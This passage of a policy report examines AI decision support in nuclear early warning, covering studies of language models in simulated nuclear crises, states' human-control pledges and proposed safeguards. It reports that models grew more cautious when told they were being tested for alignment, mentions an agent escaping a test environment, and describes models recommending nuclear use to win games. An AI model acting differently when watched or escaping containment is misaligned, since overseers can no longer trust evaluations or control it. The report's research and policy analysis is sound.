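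| Result | Officials cancelled the operation | The school was destroyed or damaged and children died |

Time also helped, because a boarding party takes a while to assemble and its commander can turn it round until the last moment. Nobody has said how long the officials had, but they used the time to examine the report itself and not just its conclusion. Luck may have mattered too, since aircraft were already flying by then. CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had happened before, and that the armed forces had no standard joint guidelines for catching them in target selection.

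As in the ship case, a president facing a nuclear warning would understand the stakes and want to know whether the report was true, but would have much less time to find out. The officials who stopped the boarding started with a finished report and traced it back to its source. A president might have ten minutes or less, and tracing the warning in that time could succeed only if someone in the conference already had the original data and knew how to read them.

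## What language models recommend in simulated nuclear crises

Trusting software too much is more dangerous if the software leans towards escalation, and less so if it usually counsels delay. Suppose that, without advice, people would choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in a share h of crises, and that a model would recommend one in a share a. When the two disagree, people switch to the model's answer in a share s of cases. If people and the model choose independently, the share of crises in which people end up choosing a nuclear option is

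h + s(a − h)

If h is 5 per cent and s is 25 per cent, a model that recommends nuclear options in 20 per cent of crises raises the share to almost 9 per cent, while one that recommends them in 1 per cent lowers it to 4 per cent. Deference experiments measure s. Simulations of nuclear crises measure a, but few also measure h in the same crises, so they often cannot show whether the advice would make people more or less cautious.

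### The first simulations

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, play eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis. One model played all eight countries in each simulation, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each simulation ten times and scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter 2025) reports that every model escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base performed worst, and it was the only model that had not been trained to give the kinds of answers people rated highly.

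Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario. But Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the game had no nuclear options. It therefore could not show whether the models or the experts would have been more willing to use nuclear weapons.

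Elbaum and Panter then repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral, running ten simulations at each setting. Telling the model to write privately about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the score by 48 per cent. Under the original settings, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per simulation, or about six in total across the ten simulations, while no country took any with the de-escalation prompt.

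Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result is also concerning, because if fewer than fifty words can make a model this much calmer, a similarly short text might make it more aggressive. They also did not measure whether the calmer countries still achieved their objectives, which a military customer would want to know.

### Eight models as nuclear advisers

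Jensen and colleagues, from the research institute CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran by far the largest test. They told eight models to act as advisers on nuclear decision-making and gave them 76 escalation scenarios written by experts in international relations. By changing the countries involved and adding sentences that increased the pressure, they turned these into 5,916 prompts, and they put each one to every model five times. (Another 75 scenarios covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.)

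In each crisis, the model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. In one scenario, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes, and some people are calling for a high-yield nuclear strike in response. Google's Gemini recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons if the attacks continued.

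| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts with the same answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.5% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.9% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55.4% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.8% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.4% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.4% | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 47% |
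| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.0% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.2% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |

All eight models recommended nuclear use far less often than the 20 per cent expected from picking at random. Claude never recommended it in 29,580 answers, but those answers came from only 76 basic situations. If those situations were a random sample of possible crises, Claude could still recommend nuclear use in up to about 4 per cent of new ones.

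Nuclear threats were much more common. The benchmark has no correct answers, and a threat is not necessarily bad advice, since it might stop an enemy from destroying the rest of an arsenal. Jensen and colleagues worry that these tools could help normalize nuclear threats by suggesting them so readily.

Averaged over all the models, 31 per cent of recommendations to North Korea involved a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10 per cent of those to the United States. For GLM, a Chinese model, the North Korean figure was 55 per cent. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in strategy. But American planners who used such a model to play North Korea in a wargame could come to expect nuclear threats because of the model's tendencies rather than North Korea's actions.

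The models were also inconsistent. For 24 per cent of the escalation prompts, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers in its five runs. A staff officer could keep asking until the software recommended what the officer already wanted. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1. A lower setting would probably have produced more consistent answers, but it would also have hidden from the user how close the model had been to recommending something else. Consistency does not guarantee caution either, since the most consistent model, Gemini, recommended nuclear use most often.

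### Playing the leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers instead of advising them. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions, each with a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 450 for the first use of a tactical nuclear weapon and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw only the descriptions of the actions, not the values.

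At least one side reached 450 or higher on the escalation ladder in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of games reached the level of threatening to destroy cities. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a feature of the game sometimes made a move more escalatory than the player intended. No model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, even when it was losing.

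Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior sharply. In its six games without a deadline, it reached 450 only once and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached 450 in all eight games and won six. Payne suggests that its training had given it a high threshold for escalation rather than a prohibition, and that the prospect of certain defeat pushed it past that threshold.

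If that is right, it is worrying for nuclear warning, where there is always a deadline. But, as Payne acknowledges, the study did not vary the deadline separately from the scenario. The games with deadlines included one about regime survival, whose briefing contained the line "all options must be considered", and another with a call for "decisive nuclear action". The best evidence for a deadline effect comes from a game about mining rights, in which GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons even though there was no such threat to the nation's survival.

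### How the rules encouraged escalation

The rules of Payne's games partly explain the high rate of nuclear use. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but mutual destruction ended the game only if both chose all-out war on the same turn. A player trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate further than its opponent and almost none to make a concession. This scoring explains at least part of the absence of concessions, which Payne finds "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

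The 95 per cent figure also covers more than nuclear use, because the two steps just below all-out war, at 850 and 950, are threats and preparations but are above the 450 threshold. Payne reports three occasions when a state apparently made such a threat although no one had used a nuclear weapon. Even if those were three separate games with no nuclear use, 17 of the 21 games would still involve it. Accidents may account for some of those 17, because an accident could turn a nuclear threat at 350 into a nuclear strike at 450.

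These rules do not explain why the models behaved so differently. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 played under the same scoring but mostly held back, and it lost as a result.

One of Payne's scenarios comes close to a false alarm. The briefing reported with high confidence that the opponent was in the final stages of preparing a nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne apparently gave this briefing to both sides, although neither had yet decided to act. In one of these games, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another, Claude de-escalated on the fourth turn, reasoning that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations. Two games are too few to compare the models, but they show that models don't always escalate in response to an alarming report.

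The models' predictions also matter because people are more likely to ask software what an enemy will do than to let it choose a response. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' next moves by an average of 43 points on the ladder, and Gemini overestimated them by 55. An adviser with Gemini's tendency could make an ambiguous warning look more like an attack, while GPT-5.2's tendency would make an adviser more reassuring, even during a real attack.

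### When winning is all that counts

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) put nine models in the role of adviser to a country called Alpha in a board game. Its rival, Beta, has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. After nine scripted rounds, the model chooses a single action on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Launching always wins the game. In the prompt, Touchent tells the model that Alpha's leaders expect to win, and never mentions civilians or ethics. Touchent ran every combination of model, language and scenario 30 times.

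Three of these models also appear in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, and the results could hardly be more different.

| Model | Nuclear use in the benchmark | Launches when Alpha is losing | Launches when level | Launches when winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Under 0.01% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9% | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.8% | 100% | 83% | 100% |

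(The launch rates are for prompts in English.)

Both tests asked for a single piece of advice, so the difference cannot come from models playing a leader in one test and advising a leader in the other. It probably arose because Touchent's prompt removed almost every reason not to launch. A person might also choose to launch in a board game if doing so won the game and harmed no one. Touchent chose this framing partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike.

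Some models' responses still included reasons for restraint. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when Alpha was level or ahead, but launched in 90 per cent of runs when Alpha was losing. A planner who defined success narrowly and left out harm to people could therefore get very different advice depending on which model the military had bought.

### How far wording changes the answer

Touchent's main finding is that language can affect whether a model launches. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Its reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral duty or the loss of civilian lives. But most of the models that launched almost every time in English also did so in Japanese.

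A follow-up test produced an even larger change without switching languages. Telling Claude Sonnet to write out all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, an effect that someone drafting such an instruction would be unlikely to expect. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent.

Other wording changes had much smaller effects. In the benchmark, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not significantly change them for the other five models.

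Telling models that they are being tested can also change their answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to act as a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war. The question did not mention nuclear weapons. Each model rated its willingness from 0 to 100, ten times for each of 32 versions of the decision. The average rating was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, and every model became less willing.

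The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. A military buyer who told a model the purpose of a safety test could therefore see more caution than officers would see when using it. The same could happen if a model recognised a test without being told, though Chupilkin did not examine that.

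### What people would have done

Jensen and colleagues, Touchent, and Payne did not test people on the crises they gave the models. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use in the games remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders have never faced a scoring system that rewarded them for escalating one step higher. People in a laboratory can also be less restrained than real leaders. In the thesis experiment modelled on Petrov's dilemma, people without AI advice launched a first strike more often than any model in the benchmark recommended nuclear use, although the crises were too different for a fair comparison.

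*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which did include human participants, found that both the models and the people chose more severe actions in the second round of its geopolitical simulations than in the first. The people escalated less than the models did. Rivera and colleagues' finding that models escalate as a crisis unfolds therefore does not by itself show that models are worse than people, who may also escalate.

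The role a model plays could also affect its answers. Payne gave each leader a biography and described one as unpredictable, ambitious and willing to take high risks, so some of the aggression may have come from playing the character. Each model played both leaders and kept its own style, so the biographies do not explain the differences between models, but they could have raised escalation overall. To measure the effect of the role, researchers would need to give the same model the same crisis twice, once as the leader and once as the adviser.

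### Whether the models lean one way

The studies differ on whether models are biased towards escalation or restraint. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than experts, and the models in Payne's and Touchent's studies often chose nuclear weapons in games that rewarded their use. In the benchmark, which set no score to maximise, models nearly always avoided nuclear use and often recommended no escalation at all. The more consistent pattern is that many models pursue the goal they are given, and that the nuclear taboo restrains some of them much less when the goal is simply to win.

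It is also unclear whether newer models are more cautious than older ones. GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use in one test and always did in another, so results from different tests cannot establish a trend across generations. Rivera and colleagues would have to rerun their original simulation on current models to find out. Chupilkin's results for newer models do not settle the question because they measure willingness to start a war, not willingness to use nuclear weapons in one.

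A military system would differ from all of these models. It might have classified data, specialised training, standing instructions and access to other software, any of which could make its advice more or less aggressive. Jensen and colleagues say that each such system needs its own tests. The public results are still relevant because, as Elbaum and Panter note, companies often start with off-the-shelf models when building the versions they sell to governments. But these results mostly concern what a model recommends once it has accepted the facts of a crisis. Petrov had to decide whether the reported attack was real, and a model that never recommended a nuclear strike could still tell a president that a false alarm was real.

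## What nuclear-armed states have said about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised or endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. Most of their statements concern who decides to use the weapons, so a president who launched because software made a false alarm look real would still be complying with them. Only the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan have accepted wording that also covers the information behind the decision, and none of the four has publicly defined what that wording requires.

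### Deciding, executing and informing

A state can promise human control over three parts of a nuclear launch. If the promise covers the decision, only a person can choose to use nuclear weapons. If it covers execution, people must also help carry out the decision, for example by sending the order and turning the keys. If it covers informing the decision, people must take part in detecting missiles, assessing the threat and preparing options, which software also helps to do.

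AI decision support affects the information a leader has before deciding, so only a promise about informing can restrict it. Suppose the leader in the earlier hypothetical false alarm believed the 94 per cent figure and ordered a launch. She would have made the decision herself, and crews would have carried it out by hand. Her government would have kept any promise about deciding and executing, even though software had made one patch of glare look like three separate sources.

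The wording below comes mainly from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a summary of official statements that was last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Operative words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" (2026) | Informing and executing |
| Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" (2022); joint pledge with France and the United States (2022) | The decision; informing and executing under the joint pledge |
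| France | Human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" (joint pledge, 2022) | Informing and executing |
| China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024) | The decision |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026) | Unclear |
| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" (2026) | The decision |
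| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions"; endorsed a 2024 text on informing and executing | The decision; informing and executing under the 2024 text |
| Israel | No known statement | Nothing |
| North Korea | No known statement about AI | Nothing |

India has been the most open about the room that a promise of human decision-making leaves for AI elsewhere in nuclear command. India (2025) told a UN committee that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that AI could improve nuclear command systems. The two positions are consistent, because better warning software would leave the decision with a person. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy similarly promised human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

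### How "informing" entered the American pledge

Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House in mid-2021, told ChinaTalk that he had suggested promising not to use AI for nuclear decision-making. Pentagon officials found the idea odd. He thinks a sentence on the subject got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because they had bigger things to argue about.

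The final sentence went further than McGuire's suggestion, stating that "in all cases" a human would stay in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. McGuire favours using AI in early warning. His account is one participant's memory, but it suggests that at least some of the people behind the pledge did not mean to keep AI out of threat assessment.

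The United States, Britain and France made a very similar promise in August 2022, in a joint working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the three allies, Russia and China) and bars its other members from acquiring the weapons. The allies used the phrase "human control and involvement" rather than "human in the loop". "Control" may be stronger, since it implies that a person can change the result as well as approve it.

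American officials then tried to spread the wording. Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, writes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the State Department put it in the original 2023 draft of a voluntary declaration on military AI, but that the current version omits it. The Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, does include the wording. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the document.

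When Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China accepted nothing broader, and the statement did not mention informing or executing that decision. American officials had worked for a couple of years to get it. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement, because the two governments only put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting.

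The US Congress addressed how a launch order is carried out in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The section makes it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons, meaning that someone must act deliberately to carry out the order. The principle does not cover how the president decides to give that order, so a president could rely entirely on an AI assessment without violating it.

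In May 2026 the Trump administration reaffirmed the human-in-the-loop policy in its report to that year's NPT conference, but changed the wording slightly. The 2022 review required a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, while the 2026 report commits to one "for informing and executing" them. Read literally, the new wording might require only one person somewhere between the sensors and the president, rather than one at every critical step. But the old wording also let officials exempt a step by calling it uncritical. The drafters were probably just shortening the sentence, since the same administration had joined Britain and France in repeating the fuller wording seven months earlier.

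### China, Russia, India and Pakistan

China's white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" in order "to prevent unauthorized actions". The danger it describes is a weapon acting without permission. If software misled a leader into ordering a launch, the leader would still be responsible for the decision and the launch would still be authorised.

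Russia's wording is broad. In its 2026 report to the NPT conference, Russia gives human involvement and judgement a decisive role "in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's top leaders, and calls this approach an "immutable constant". (These quotations come from an unofficial machine translation, so the exact words may not be reliable.) The field of nuclear weapons presumably includes early warning, and the reference to judgement is closer to what Petrov did than anything in the American pledge. But Russia has not identified any task that a person must perform.

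Russia has also resisted being more specific about human control. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, it described human control over weapons that use AI as an important constraint and held the human decision-maker responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control", "traceability" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. An officer would need traceability and explainability to question an AI system's confidence score.

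India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions "regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control. This is broader than India's earlier statement about decisions to use them. It might extend to decisions to raise the alert level or move warheads, but it still doesn't cover advice from AI to the people making those decisions.

Pakistan has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It called this a principle it supports, which is slightly weaker than a promise about its own forces. By endorsing the Seoul text, it also accepted human involvement in informing those decisions, which neither India nor China did in the statements above.

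### Israel and North Korea

The Arms Control Association lists no statement by either country. Both voted against the 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, but that does not show that they oppose human control, because the United States, Britain and France also voted against it.

In the committee debate before the vote, the Israeli and North Korean delegates explained their positions on other drafts but did not mention this one (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). Israel has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it would be hard for it to promise to keep them under human control.

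The closest North Korea has come to stating a position on human control is a 2022 law on its nuclear forces. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole command, but also provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. It does not mention AI, and "automatic" could mean that officers would carry out a plan Kim had approved in advance. Even so, the strike provision is hard to reconcile with a promise that a person will make every decision to use nuclear weapons.

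### What "in the loop" means for a warning

The American pledge on informing decisions is the most relevant to decision support, but the concept of a human in the loop comes from weapon systems. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's 2012 definition covers systems that "require human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". An operator who authorises a shot knows what will happen next, but it is much less clear what someone is authorising when a computer estimates that five missiles are probably on their way.

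On the weakest reading of human control, a person only has to receive the software's assessment and pass it on. The officer in the hypothetical false alarm did that, so by this standard she was in the loop throughout, even though her display left out most of the evidence against an attack.

Under a stricter reading, no assessment could move up the chain until a person had approved it. This would rule out a machine-to-machine feed that sent alerts straight to a president's conference. The Soviet system of 1983 would also have broken the rule, because its alarm had gone up the chain automatically before Petrov reported that it was false. But the officer with the fused display could still approve a false warning, since having to approve it would not give her any more evidence.

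The pledge would protect human friction best if it required a person to examine the underlying data, not just the fused display, and reach a separate judgement. No nuclear-armed state has said it accepts such a rule, and it would be difficult to apply to every step. If a filter rejected 1,000 false tracks a day and an officer spent 30 seconds checking each one, the checks would take more than eight hours. An officer who found every rejection correct, day after day, would probably soon stop looking carefully.

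The United States could avoid this problem by deciding that such filtering is not "critical", in which case the 2022 wording would not cover it. Su and colleagues found in October 2025 that states had not clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight.

It is also unclear how long the pledge would apply once a nuclear war had begun. "In all cases" seems to cover the whole war. But McGuire insists on human control only for the first decision to use nuclear weapons, and expects that AI would probably make many later decisions, perhaps including some about further nuclear use. Vaddi suggests that, decades from now, a president might approve an overall plan and leave autonomous systems to carry out individual strikes. Neither man was speaking for the government. Still, if two former officials who know the policy well see this much room for delegation, an adversary could reasonably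 see it too.

The pledge has some value because it gives an official who objects to a fully automatic warning system a written policy to cite, and it commits the government to involving people before the decision as well as at launch. But it does not require those people to know enough to disagree with the software.

### The General Assembly's demand

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, its first devoted to AI in nuclear command systems. Mexico led the drafting. The resolution's main paragraph demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons.

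The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on how they would put this into practice, and to affirm that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It asked them to voluntarily report these measures to relevant forums, as far as national security allowed.

The introductory paragraphs list concerns about how AI informs decision-makers, namely "induced distortions in decision-making environments", shorter response times, and misleading or hallucinated outputs. But the paragraphs that call for action contain no request for states to show people the data behind an assessment or to test whether operators trust it too much. A commander who could switch off the warning software would have control and oversight of it even if they could not tell when it was wrong.

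The demand's scope also depends on how each state defines a nuclear command system. Su and colleagues report that the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness and planning, whereas in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command-and-control systems. Two governments could therefore accept the same demand and apply it to different systems.

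The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, although seven say they support human control.

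### Why the nuclear states did not support it

Speaking for the three Western nuclear powers, France objected in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the draft resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. It also repeated the three states' promise of human control in informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The objection has some merit, because the resolution mentions uses of AI in disarmament and in reducing nuclear risk but not that AI could catch false alarms.

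That is still a weak reason to oppose a demand that the three governments say they already meet. They may have been more reluctant to publish how they would put human control into practice, though they did not mention this in their statement.

Russia objected that the Assembly was acting too early, because states had no shared definition of AI or human control. It also thought nuclear powers should lead any discussion of the subject, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. A year earlier, Russia had opposed several of the proposed terms, which helped keep the definitions unsettled. But it was right that promises with undefined terms, such as the American phrase "in the loop", are open to different interpretations.

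India abstained because it thought the subject needed more discussion and did not want states to stigmatise a whole technology. In the debate before the vote, China and Pakistan explained their votes on other drafts but gave no reason for abstaining on this one.

Some of the criticism came from countries without nuclear weapons. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland voted for the resolution but thought it overlooked what human control specifically requires for nuclear weapons. It also thought one paragraph confused ordinary digital faults with weaknesses particular to AI. Japan, which abstained, wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt complained that the drafters had made the text much less ambitious to reach agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had rejected it anyway.

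A broader resolution on military AI passed on the same day by 167 votes to 5. The United States, which had supported a similar text in 2024, voted against it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. The resolution led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. India's ambassador said there that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. Kimball judged the exchanges inconclusive.

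### What was binding by December 2026

The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, so it produced no agreement on AI. Kimball says the five recognised nuclear powers had already forced the removal of any passage that would have committed them to disarmament negotiations, or even to urgent discussions. The final draft called only for "constructive dialogue" among them. The main result on AI was that the United States, Russia and France restated their positions in their national reports. Any agreement would have left out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty.

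None of the international statements is legally binding. The 2022 working paper and the Seoul text are political promises, and General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations even when they use the word "demands". Section 1638 is American law, but it declares a policy and uses the word "should", so a court probably could not enforce it. The posture review's pledge is executive policy, which any president can change, so the Trump administration's decision to keep it is mildly encouraging. That administration often rejected its predecessor's positions on AI.

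Outsiders have no way to verify any of these promises either. A visiting officer might watch a launch drill and confirm that people turn the keys, but a drill would not prove what would happen in a war. To check a promise about how decisions are informed, the visitor would have to see what the warning officers see, what the software discards and how officers handle a doubtful result. Few states would reveal that, because it would help an enemy learn how to fool their sensors. The next software update could also make the visitor's findings out of date.

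Governments have held little sustained discussion of these problems. Experts from the five NPT nuclear powers met online in June 2024 to discuss AI and nuclear weapons, according to Su and colleagues. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026), Kimball wrote that nuclear-weapon states had still not held sustained talks on how to put human control into practice. He urged President Trump and President Xi to begin such talks at their summit in Washington that month.

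The states pressing hardest for rules on human control have no nuclear weapons. At a meeting in early December 2026, the 75 members of a separate treaty, which bans nuclear weapons outright, called for the weapons to remain under human control. The nuclear powers did not attend, as the Mexican newspaper Zócalo reported in *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

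## Whether the proposed safeguards would preserve human restraint

Calls for human control over nuclear weapons leave open what an officer should see when a warning arrives and how long she should have to question it. Some of the 32 experts the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) interviewed worried that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

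Work on such safeguards is at an early stage. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, which outlines a joint project to design them, calls existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot". The project plans to test its own proposals in tabletop exercises. Most proposed safeguards still rest on reasoning or on evidence from outside nuclear command.

A good safeguard protects an identifiable kind of friction without making it much harder to carry out a legitimate launch order. Ideally, someone can also check that it works. A government's own inspectors, with the right clearances, could check most of the proposed measures, but a rival government could check very few. A safeguard can still be useful when rivals can't check it, because a state that stops its own officers from misreading a warning is safer whether or not its rivals believe it has done so.

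### Banning recommendations to launch

The simplest rule would let software describe an apparent attack but not propose or rank nuclear responses. Kimball also wants to bar the use of AI-assisted software in choosing targets, both for war plans and for "adaptive nuclear targeting" after a nuclear war has begun. A ban would protect the leader's deliberation, because the options would come from people the leader could question. It would have little disadvantage at the start of a war, when the president has printed plans to choose from. The disadvantage might grow later, since planners could not use software to remove targets that an earlier strike had destroyed.

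An AI's recommendation can influence a leader who still makes the launch decision. In the small thesis experiment modelled on Petrov's dilemma, a wrong recommendation from an AI that had seemed reliable apparently led more people to launch. Singer argues in AI Frontiers that no government is likely to delegate a launch to a machine, which might suggest that the ban is unnecessary, but leaders could still be influenced in this way.

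More seriously, the ban would not cover threat assessments. The display in the earlier hypothetical false alarm showed no recommendation, but its figure of 94 per cent could still have led to a launch.

A ban on recommending a launch could also create an unintended signal. If the software could still recommend waiting, officers would soon learn to read a missing recommendation as support for launching. The rule would therefore have to cover all advice on nuclear responses, including advice to hold back. In the largest public test, most models gave that advice far more often than advice to use nuclear weapons.

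Inspectors could check which kinds of output an official system can produce. They would have more trouble stopping a staff officer from asking a chatbot on another network, as the analyst in the Chinese ship case reportedly did.

### A warning channel without AI

Kimball wants early-warning algorithms to remain physically disconnected from launch authority. This would prevent software from firing a weapon, but a person could still read the software's false assessment and report it to the president.

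A separate warning channel would address that problem. Conventional software would send satellite and radar readings to a second group of officers, who would independently report what they saw. American commanders had something similar in 1979 and 1980, when sensor lines that bypassed NORAD's computer showed no missiles. Few of the other proposals have such good historical evidence.

The benefit of having two channels depends on how many sources of error they share. Suppose the AI channel raises a false alarm in one alert window in 10,000, and the plain channel in one in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only one window in ten million. But if one in ten of the AI channel's false alarms starts in the satellite, as the 1983 false alarm from glare did, the plain channel will show those too. Both will then be wrong in about one window in 100,000, a hundred times as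 often.

Requiring the two channels to agree would also make real attacks easier to miss. If one detects 99 per cent of attacks and the other 95 per cent, and they miss different ones, they will agree on only about 94 per cent of attacks. A commander worried about being unable to use the weapons when needed could treat a disagreement as a reason to check again instead of a veto.

A plain channel would lack some of AI's most useful abilities, such as recognising a failing sensor, which Agahi describes. It would show more false tracks, and officers might learn to ignore it. However, officers could use the AI channel to find attacks and consult the plain channel only after the AI had reported one. False tracks on quiet days would then hardly matter, but the plain channel could not catch an attack that the AI had missed.

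Inspectors can trace cables and list the programs on a computer more easily than they can predict a model's behaviour. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) draws a similar lesson from an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. The incident showed that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, and that layered barriers should keep AI tools away from data and functions they are not authorised to use. It did not show that a model could penetrate nuclear command.

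The inspectors would still have to decide what counts as AI. A contractor might put machine learning into a satellite's own processing, and then neither channel would be free of it.

### Showing the evidence beside the assessment

The European Leadership Network says that, at a minimum, leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, writing about military AI in general, argues that someone who does not understand why software recommended a strike "cannot meaningfully authorize it". The Center also wants armed forces to document every use of AI, so that investigators can find out where the reasoning failed or whether an enemy corrupted the data.

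In the hypothetical false alarm, a better display would have traced the three supporting sources to one satellite track and counted them as one. It would have shown the second satellite's empty readings and noted that the radars could not yet have detected a missile. It could also have separated the strength of the sensor evidence from the assumed chance of an attack, so that the officer could see how much of the 94 per cent came from that assumption. These changes would protect her doubts about the data, and would also protect the leader's deliberation if the same display were shown in the conference.

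A label marking AI output might do little by itself, because people in the aircraft experiments did not generally trust an AI adviser less than a human one. But a label would give commanders a reason to ask for the original source. Officials reportedly called off the boarding of the Chinese ship after they worked out that AI had produced the report.

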